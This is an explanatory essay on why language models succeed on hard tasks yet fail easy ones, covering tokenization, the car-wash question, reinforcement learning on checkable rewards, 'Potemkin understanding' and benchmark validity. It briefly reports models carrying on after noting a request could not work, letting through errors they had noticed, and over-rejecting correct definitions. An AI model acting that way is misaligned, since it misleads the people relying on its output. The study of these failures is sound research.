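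Counting itself is also difficult. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how many times a letter occurred than on how the word divided into tokens. Small open models tested in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer almost every time, usually 1.

Reasoning models get around the problem by writing a word out letter by letter before they count. This works, but *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that it could take tens or hundreds of times as many tokens, and that o4-mini's accuracy dropped sharply when its reasoning was limited. We should therefore expect failures in spelling, rhyme and word puzzles, especially when a model answers quickly, but tokenization doesn't explain other failures, such as bad advice about a car wash.

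### A detail can outweigh the goal

The car-wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. In the post, the car wash was 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They calculated a score, s = log p(walk) − log p(drive). A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score favours walking. Six of the models gave walking a higher probability than driving on every wording of the car-wash question, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to 13.8 (about a million to one).

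To find out which words mattered, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal. When the replacement contradicted the original, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. When the replacement was neutral, it had 1.2 to 19 times as much. The distance seems to matter more, but the ratio depends so much on the wording that the researchers base their conclusions on a different test.

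In that test, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip for coffee. With coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. With a car wash, driving is right at every distance, so a model that took proper account of the goal would have a flat curve. None did. For each model, the car-wash curve had roughly the same shape as the coffee curve, but was lower:

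s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The goal therefore counted in favour of driving, but a short distance could outweigh it. The six models that failed did not switch to driving until the distance was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but its answer came from the same kind of sum. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, and δ was about −2.5. The sum is about −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. The answer was right because the coffee score favoured walking only slightly.

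In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models, including leading commercial ones, on 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in each pair differed in one fact that changed the right answer. One pair swapped a couch for a lamp, which a person can carry. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more cautious option, such as taking the car.

| | When it was needed | When it wasn't needed |
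|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

(The human figures are flattering, because the researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed.)

Models now get most such questions right, but the original weakness persists. When something had to be present at the destination, as with the car, the ten models answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of hidden condition. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

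The models seem to have the relevant knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026) suggests that they have learned from countless examples that people walk to nearby places, and that they fail to apply what they know about cars. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,145 requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, rejecting 54.8% of the requests. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried on anyway.

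Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had failed to use a relevant fact in a task and asked about the fact on its own. The models could often supply it, which supports the view that they had knowledge they didn't use. The researchers selected requests that made a model fail, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

The form of a question can mislead a model too. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles so that the answers changed. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the original answers to the altered versions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models made the reverse mistake, looking for a trick in about half of the questions that sounded like riddles but had plain answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this.

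Models don't necessarily do better when the right answer is famous, either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found no sign that models did better on research findings that other papers had cited more often. One well-known study found that more parents arrived late at day-care centres after the centres began fining them for it. Accuracy on this case was 39%, presumably because most people would expect a fine to reduce lateness. The non-significant result can't rule out an effect of familiarity, but it suggests that how often a fact appears matters less when a strong cue points to a different answer.

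If this account is right, models should fail most often when a prominent detail suggests one answer and an unstated condition requires another. Such cases are common in practical advice, because people rarely state what they consider obvious.

### A model that solved only hard puzzles

A commercial model's training data is too large and too secret for anyone outside the company to trace a failure to its source. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training his own small model. He used the same type of program as ChatGPT but trained it only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

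Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols represented the starting board, and each later one showed which tile to move. He shuffled a million boards at random, had a conventional program solve them, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the solutions.

The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It made the same moves as the conventional program on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards. It couldn't have memorized the answers, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards and it was trained on a million.

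Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made several unnecessary moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. Its confidence didn't reveal these mistakes, because it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Easy boards are rare among random ones. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million random boards will most likely include none. Bhatia's model was nearly perfect on the kinds of boards it had plenty of examples of and got much worse as the boards became easier, whereas people start by learning the easy ones.

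Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from solved. The model completed that last move correctly thousands of times in Bhatia's tests, but it had never seen such a board with no moves before it. What it learned seems to depend on where the board appeared in a solution, which a person would consider irrelevant.

The experiment shows that next-word training can produce uneven abilities on its own, without tokens that hide letters or rewards that favour mathematics. It doesn't show that this is why chatbots fail, because their training text covers far more and contains plenty of easy questions. The closest parallel is with facts that people find too obvious to write down, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

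### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning adds another source of unevenness. It requires a score for every answer, and scores are cheap only where a computer can do the checking. With the method that DeepSeek-R1 made famous, one round of training on a mathematics problem goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the problem, say eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives it a score r, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
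3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer is than the group as a whole, A = (r − m) / σ, where m is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the answers all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

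Developers can check a model's code by running it. They can't check a letter of condolence this way, so they have to rely on ratings from people, or from a second model that imitates those ratings. Ratings measure social signals reasonably well, but they are less reliable for judging whether instructions for repairing a boiler will work, because the rater is unlikely to try them.

Andrej Karpathy argues that tasks are easier to automate when their results are easier to verify. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that coding agents can now restructure an entire body of code in an hour, while OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles simple questions. In his account, code and mathematics gain more than writing or consulting because developers can check the answers automatically.

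The mechanism is convincing, but the example is weak evidence for it. Karpathy acknowledges that the free products run on outdated models, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. A better test would measure one model's programming and advice before and after this kind of training.

### Does training on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

If training on mathematics improved everything else, checkable rewards wouldn't make models very uneven. There is some evidence that the benefits spread. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, did far better than earlier models on odd tasks such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words, which developers would have had little reason to teach. Reasoning models also learned to spell words out when counting letters. The strongest coding agents began writing Python programs to generate Brainfuck code without anyone suggesting it.

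But these tasks all have exact answers, and reasoning models can still fail on them when the rules change. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained two small models by reinforcement learning and tested them on problems with altered rules. In one problem, addition came before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14, but the model ignored the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. Much larger models may do better.

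Models can also fail to work carefully when a problem requires it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models that learned to reason by imitating other models' answers. These models rechecked simple factual answers too much and unusual arithmetic, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12), too little. Whether they rechecked their work depended partly on irrelevant words rather than on the structure of the problem.

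Writing out the steps also helps less when the right answer is counterintuitive. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, writing out the steps multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in ordinary cases and by about 5 in counterintuitive ones. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step about their paired questions, the instruction made almost no difference to whether the models responded to the changed fact.

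So the habit of working in steps seems to carry over quite well, and better than the judgment of what a question requires. None of these experiments tested whether training on mathematics makes a model better at consoling a friend or explaining a boiler repair, tasks for which Karpathy's account predicts the smallest gains.

### Will more training remove the unevenness?

Karpathy's 2024 post showed that he didn't consider jaggedness a fundamental problem. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less optimistic. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new kinds of cases. He called this "a very fundamental thing".

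The two views can be reconciled. Karpathy's is about whether developers can close the gaps, and Sutskever's is about how much a model learns from its examples. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix Bhatia's model, as Karpathy would expect. But a person who could solve the hard boards wouldn't need those extra examples, which illustrates Sutskever's point.

Developers have closed some gaps quickly, including much of the gap in clock reading. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had measured a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra using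 its standard test software.

That result also counts against a claim by Julian Togelius and colleagues, reported in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen. They may still be right about the broader point that game-playing systems often fail after small changes to a game.

However, higher scores don't show whether developers made models better at learning in general or trained them on tasks similar to those in the test. The strawberry question suggests that developers do sometimes train on similar tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that by November 2025 leading chatbots counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but made mistakes with misspelled and made-up words. It also presents signs that developers had trained some models on the strawberry question itself.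 If they did, that training corrected the answer without fully fixing the models' ability to count letters.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, thinks models' main weakness is how they respond to failure. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says they have no very good way to update their knowledge when they fail. That claim is too strong within a single session. Sharma and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly, failed the tests, and then wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck code that passed. The strongest agents also reused such code on later problems. But this changed only the session's files, not the model, so a new session without those files would start from the same place.

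The two views predict different results on tests that nobody has trained for. If general training is enough, each new generation of models should start closer to the human score on such tests. If models generalise poorly in some basic way, new tests should keep revealing wide gaps that close only after developers learn about the tests. Progress on clocks and ARC-AGI-3 fits either view, because developers knew about both tests well before models achieved high scores.

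## Whether uneven failure shows a lack of understanding

Researchers asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so clearly and correctly. When it tried to write in that scheme, its lines didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when the researchers asked about its verse.

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that the model never understood its own explanation. The argument runs:

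1. Whoever understands a concept can both explain it and apply it.
2. Language models often explain a concept correctly and then misapply it.
3. So in those cases they don't understand the concept, and a correct explanation from a model doesn't show that it does.

Explaining a rhyme scheme is a factual exchange, and writing a verse on request is following an instruction. In this argument, then, failure at one level is a reason to doubt success at the other.

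The first premise is too strong. Most English speakers know when to say "a" or "the", but few could state the rule. The argument doesn't require that people can state a rule, only that they can apply a concept they understand. Whether the argument succeeds then depends largely on what "can" means, since Maya may understand the ABAB rhyme scheme and still fail to produce a verse in ten seconds with guests at the door.

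### Why a few questions can be enough to test a person

The rhyme example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), who named such cases after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They started by asking why teachers trust a handful of exam questions when nobody can check a pupil's verdict on every possible poem.

They answer that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question about syllables will reveal the mistake.

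In their notation, X is the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

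No person can answer all the keystone questions about a concept correctly and still misunderstand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets at least one other question about the concept wrong.

Keystones work for models too if models can have only the interpretations that people have. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim the converse, that human tests are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand things as people do. That doesn't follow. A model that thought every line of a haiku had six syllables would have an unusual misconception, but it would still get the question about syllables wrong. The tests are invalid only if a model can have a misconception and still answer every question correctly.

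### How often models misapplied what they had defined

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory (the study of strategic choices) and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, write examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

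The table shows how often some of the models failed after defining the concept correctly. The paper doubles the error rate for judging so that random guessing scores 1, but the table gives the rate before doubling.

| | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
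| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These are high rates for concepts the models had just defined. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give the tests to people, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Some of the tasks would be hard for many people. One was to construct a game in which, at equilibrium, a player chooses the first action with a stated probability. A student could define that kind of equilibrium and still get the arithmetic wrong.

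For the psychological biases, models had to say whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements about a stranger's motives.

The researchers also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues took the contradictions as a sign of conflicting ideas about the same concept, a fair reading of GPT-4o's result.

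DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to explain because its answers were almost always consistent with each other, yet it failed 39% of the writing tasks. It may have had stable misconceptions, or it may have understood the concepts but failed to meet the extra conditions, such as avoiding adjectives or including the word "gravity".

In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and marked their own answers. In about 31% of cases, the mark differed from the expected one. A mismatch means the model made at least one mistake, but not necessarily in the answer. In one example, a Claude model correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected that answer.

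### Do newer models show the same gap?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Potemkin tests on 2026 models, so the rates above describe systems from 2024 and early 2025. Other researchers have tested newer models for similar gaps, with mixed results.

An earlier version of this idea runs in the opposite direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without being able to understand it. Models of that time often matched or beat people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing between candidate answers or answering questions about their own output. People can usually understand more than they can produce, and most of us can follow a novel we couldn't have written.

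*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the more human pattern in newer models. On one type of task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 at judging whether answers were acceptable but only 0.67 at listing the acceptable answers. With its reasoning mode on, its listing score rose to 0.98 and the gap nearly disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 started with a smaller gap on that task, and it also shrank. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty with listing came from too little working time rather than a lack of knowledge.

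More time to reason doesn't always help. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what a character in a story would do, given what the character knew. The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 0.7, compared with 0.92 for people, and longer reasoning brought no clear improvement.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports the widest gap. Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people know and believe. Suppose someone moved the chairs out of Maya's shed while Tom was away. An explicit question would be whether Tom knows this, and an applied question would be where he will go to get the chairs. On one benchmark, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly but only 27.5% of the applied ones. On a second benchmark, the gaps ranged from about zero to 8.5 percentage points,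 and on a third, a Qwen model did better on one of the supposedly harder tasks. Better prompts and other interventions closed part of the gap.

Models may not reliably understand even the definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) showed five models definitions from an international standard, along with incorrect versions made by deleting a phrase or swapping a few words. The models were much better at spotting the incorrect definitions than at accepting the correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most tended to reject definitions whether or not they were correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept them and let through problems it had noticed.

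Some of the rejections may have been justified. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets "the structure of a neural network and how it is trained". A well-informed reader could object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too.

The second premise is therefore true of many models and tasks, but the size of the gap varies enormously with the test.

### Mitchell's argument from strange errors

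In her essay for The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell draws a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Models that could solve such problems did much worse when irrelevant details like this were added. Someone who pictured the fruit wouldn't subtract the five small kiwis.

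Mitchell argues that such errors, along with language models' inconsistency, poor generalisation and lack of a grounded connection to truth, are evidence about their internal models of the world. She concludes that if they have any, "those internal models are not like ours". This claim is more careful than the conclusion of the Potemkin argument, because a system can represent the world differently from us and still represent it. The London Underground map, for example, badly misrepresents walking distances but is an excellent guide to changing trains.

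Her inference has two weak points. First, some of the errors resemble ones that people make. In a well-known French experiment from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36. Second, a model can give an odd answer for reasons other than a strange understanding of the world. Models miscount letters partly because they receive text as tokens instead of letters, whatever they may have learned about words.

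Correct answers can mislead in the same way. Mitchell describes a program that classified skin lesions accurately, but partly by checking whether the photograph contained a ruler, since doctors more often put one beside a malignant lesion. Researchers who study babies and animals have long used control experiments to rule out such shortcuts, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should do so too.

### Competence and performance

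Control experiments can also work in a model's favour, by ruling out trivial reasons for a failure. The idea comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb still knows English grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models.

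The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He wrote mainly about programs that label images, which sometimes fail in ways that no person would. He argued that researchers should make the comparison "species-fair" by giving both sides the same constraints before concluding that the machine lacks an ability. For example, tiny changes to a photograph can make a program mislabel it. The same changes don't fool people, but that may be partly because people can't see them.

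The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of judging language models unfairly in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). One is to overlook side factors that stop a model from showing what it can do, such as a confusing question format or too little space to work out an answer. The other is to dismiss a model's method, even though it works, because people would use a different one.

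Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences revealed a side factor of the first kind, since people had received instructions and practice that the models hadn't. The Potemkin study has a similar imbalance. The psychologists who judged whether a Reddit post showed naive cynicism had a definition of the term on the screen, but the question to the models, as Mancoridis and colleagues describe it, only named the concept.

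The false-belief test, a standard test of theory of mind, is a clearer case. In the original version, from the early 1980s, children hear a story in which Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is out. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. None of the three-year-olds correctly chose the blue cupboard, while 86% of the children between six and nine did.

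Tomer Ullman altered such stories in 2023. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is now transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still said that she would believe it held chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to a missing inference, from "the bag is transparent" to "she can see what is inside". Many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out that step.

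This suggests that the models could represent what someone believes, so the failure didn't show that they lacked the concept of belief. But it also supports Mitchell, because a system that has to be told what "transparent" implies has a different picture of the world from ours. The hint that the character can see the popcorn also gave away most of the answer.

The main risk of appealing to competence is that if any failure can be attributed to performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. The appeal is useful only if its defenders identify the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and find that the model then succeeds.

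Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, would drop the notion of understanding altogether. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as everything that people say and write, and regards hidden "competence" as an invention of theorists. He points out that we don't ask whether a calculator understands 1 + 2 before accepting that it is useful. But a calculator's record on sums is an excellent guide to how it will do on the next one. People ask what a language model understands because its record is a much poorer guide, and refusing the question doesn't make its performance easier to predict.

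### Probabilities and written answers

Researchers can remove one obstacle, the need to write an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model that fails a false-belief test in its written answer may still pass when judged by the probabilities it assigns. For example, a model might give "blue" a probability of 60% and "green" 40% as the next word after "Maxi will look in the cupboard that is". The right answer is "blue", but if the model draws its words at random according to those probabilities, it will write "green" 40% of the time.

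Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used probabilities to score 17 open models on 12 stories, each with 16 versions. In half of the versions, the character saw the object move and so had a true belief about its location. The final sentence said either where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "goes" to get it.

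Larger models did better on questions about false beliefs but worse on questions about true ones. Much of this difference came from the word "thinks", which raised scores when the belief was false and lowered them when it was true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a pattern in how English speakers use the word. People seldom say "Alex thinks the book is on the shelf" when they know that it is, so the word implies that Alex is wrong. A model strongly influenced by this implication will choose the place where the object isn't, which is the right answer in a false-belief story.

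So probabilities can reveal an ability that written answers hide, but they can also show that a model got right answers partly for a shallow reason. A model that reacts to the word "thinks" may still have some grasp of belief, because related research found that the word affects people in a similar way. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) also measured probabilities, in 41 open models, and found that the models responded to what the character knew, though less than people do.

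### Two hard cases

A student might recite that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, yet be unable to write or recognise one. Most teachers would say that she had learned the sentence without learning the concept. It seems only consistent to say the same of a model that behaves this way. The models in *PHANTOM RECALL* came close to this behaviour when they gave the original solutions to altered puzzles.

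Students who cram for exams often recite definitions they don't understand. This is a problem for the Potemkin argument, which depends on the assumption that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the problem, since they wouldn't trust a student who stated the quadratic formula until they had seen her use it. They therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter test of understanding, which required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed this test were only modestly more likely to succeed on later tasks. Their evidence that models misapply concepts still holds, but they are wrong to claim that no person fails this way.

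Those who argue that a model can understand a task it fails should judge it by the standard they would apply to a student. If a student can't tell a haiku from a limerick, her teacher might suspect nerves and offer her a quiet room, more time and a worked example. If she still can't do it, the teacher can no longer blame nerves or the test conditions.

Suppose a model applies a concept correctly in nineteen attempts out of twenty. By the formal definition, one wrong verdict makes f differ from f*, so this model has potemkin understanding. But a pianist who plays a wrong note in one performance out of twenty can still play the piece. The definition doesn't allow for occasional errors because f assigns each string one fixed answer, while a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. The stricter analysis has a similar flaw. Under it, a model counted as understanding a concept if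 it got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Suppose a model fails one attempt in twenty. If all twenty attempts are at the same question and the failures are independent, taking the majority answer from three attempts cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, and the failure looks like a lapse in performance. If the attempts are at twenty different questions and the model always fails the same one, repetition won't help, and the model may not have learned what that question requires.

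### No understanding, partial understanding or a different kind

A model with no understanding of a concept should do no better than chance on new examples without surface clues, however much time and help it gets. The Potemkin results are already evidence against a complete lack of understanding in most of the models. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples for the study, and some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Even so, the models judged nearly three quarters of all the examples correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. Someone who still thinks the models have no understanding would need to identify surface clues in the examples and show that scores fall to chance without them.

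If a model partly understands a task, its failures should be limited to particular kinds of examples. A model might treat words with similar spellings as rhymes, and so wrongly accept "cough" and "though" every time, both in its own verses and in other people's. Researchers could identify which examples cause failures by changing one feature at a time, and then predict the next mistake. DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect agreement with itself is consistent with partial understanding, but GPT-4o's frequent contradictions are not, unless they were mostly lapses, in which case they should become rarer over repeated attempts.

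If understanding is organised differently in models, whether they handle a concept reliably should depend on conditions that would make no difference to a person. For example, stating that someone can see into a transparent bag helped the models but would help almost no adult. Results like this are suggestive, but behaviour alone can't show how an ability is organised. To show that, researchers would have to find the part of a model's computation that represents the concept, alter it, and see whether the model's explanations and applications of the concept both change. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took a step in this direction. They isolated a pattern of internal activity linked to the word "think" and showed, by altering it, that it drove the models' answers to the false-belief test. However, their experiment traced the influence of the word rather than of a concept of belief.

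Such an experiment could also find that explaining and applying are unrelated, as *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes. (The title uses "competence" to mean the ability to carry something out, which is closer to what Chomsky called performance.) On this account, a model learns to explain a procedure and to follow it along separate, uncoordinated pathways, a condition the paper calls "computational split-brain syndrome". One could call this a different kind of understanding or none at all, depending on whether understanding requires the explanation to guide how the model follows the procedure.

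## What a test score tells an evaluator

Anyone who chooses a model for a job has to guess how it will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on, and usually bases the guess on test scores. Schools and employers do the same with people, and developers often report their models' scores on exams written for people.

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) discusses the bar exam, which law graduates take before they can practise. A graduate who scores well will probably make a competent lawyer, because the job requires the same understanding as the exam. According to the article, a high score doesn't support the same conclusion about an AI system. The questions are identical, so the difference must come from what examiners assume about the candidates.

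### What examiners take for granted

An arithmetic exam may have only 20 sums, although the examiner cares about all the sums a pupil might meet. This small sample works because people go wrong in only a few ways. A model's mistakes may be more scattered. If it fails at one sum in a hundred, for no reason an examiner would think of, a test of 20 randomly chosen sums will miss the weakness 82% of the time.

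Examiners also rely on abilities going together. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can calm a frightened client or notice that a page of a contract is missing. It can leave these out because most people who finish law school have learned to do both. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. That is a little too strong, because models' scores share a general factor, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But that factor compares models with each other, and a client needs to know what one particular model can do.

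A third assumption is that anyone who can answer hard questions can answer easy ones. Test designers often use a formula named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability exceeds difficulty by 3, the chance is 95%, and if it exceeds it by 5, more than 99%. Some computerised exams save time by moving on to harder questions after a run of right answers, because easy ones would add almost no information about the candidate's ability.

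The formula gives each question a single difficulty for all candidates. That assumption is wrong for Bhatia's puzzle-solving model, which mastered shuffled boards but failed on one that was a single move from being solved. A computerised exam that started with an average board would have given the model harder and harder boards, and then a top mark, without testing it on the nearly solved one.

Finally, examiners assume that candidates haven't seen the answers. Mitchell points out that human exams were designed for people who haven't memorised thousands of books or much of the internet. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, and it did exceptionally well on a programming benchmark's questions from before then but much worse on later ones. That result is now old, but the problem remains because developers still train on whatever text they can get. Even if a model hasn't seen the exact questions,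 having seen very similar ones can be enough to turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a reading test asks what colour the fox in a story was. If the fox was red, a child could answer correctly without reading the story, so the question measures what she knows about foxes. The question would measure reading if the fox were blue, because what she knows about foxes would then lead her to the wrong answer.

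A test's validity depends on who takes it as well as on its questions. A spelling test that the teacher reads aloud measures spelling in most children, but in a child who is hard of hearing it partly measures hearing. Similarly, a bar exam can be a valid test of legal competence for law graduates but a poor one for language models.

Morris and colleagues want researchers to check whether models that pass tests of abilities such as memory and reasoning also do well at practical tasks. This standard is demanding, but necessary for anyone who wants to base a decision on the score. It still isn't quite enough to establish what a test measures, because a model could do well on a reasoning test and a practical task by having memorised the answers to both.

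Researchers can check what a test measures by changing things that shouldn't affect the score. If changing the names, irrelevant details or order of the options in an arithmetic test changes the score, the test is partly measuring something other than arithmetic. Researchers should also change things that *should* matter, such as the numbers, to check that the model works out the new answer instead of repeating the old one.

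Failures are just as difficult to interpret. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) describe most benchmark scores as "descriptive but not diagnostic" in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. A model that fails a reasoning problem may have reasoned badly, lost track of a detail from the first paragraph or focused on the wrong one. The score is the same in each case, but a user could fix the second problem by repeating the detail, which probably wouldn't help with the first.

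### When easy questions aren't safe

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models make more errors on questions that people find harder. It covered several generations of models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and each question had an estimate of how hard people would find it.

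Questions that were easy for people tended to be easier for the models as well. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, so people could not safely hand over even the easiest questions without checking the answers. The newer models also refused or dodged fewer questions than the older ones, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

These models are now outdated, and the best models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. The study still matters because it tested an assumption built into most benchmarks. Developers who want to show progress leave out questions that nearly every model gets right, so the leading benchmarks provide little evidence about easy tasks.

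In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rated each question on 18 scales rather than giving it a single difficulty. Each scale measures one kind of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge the question requires. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Researchers can compare a model's profile of abilities with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will get it right.

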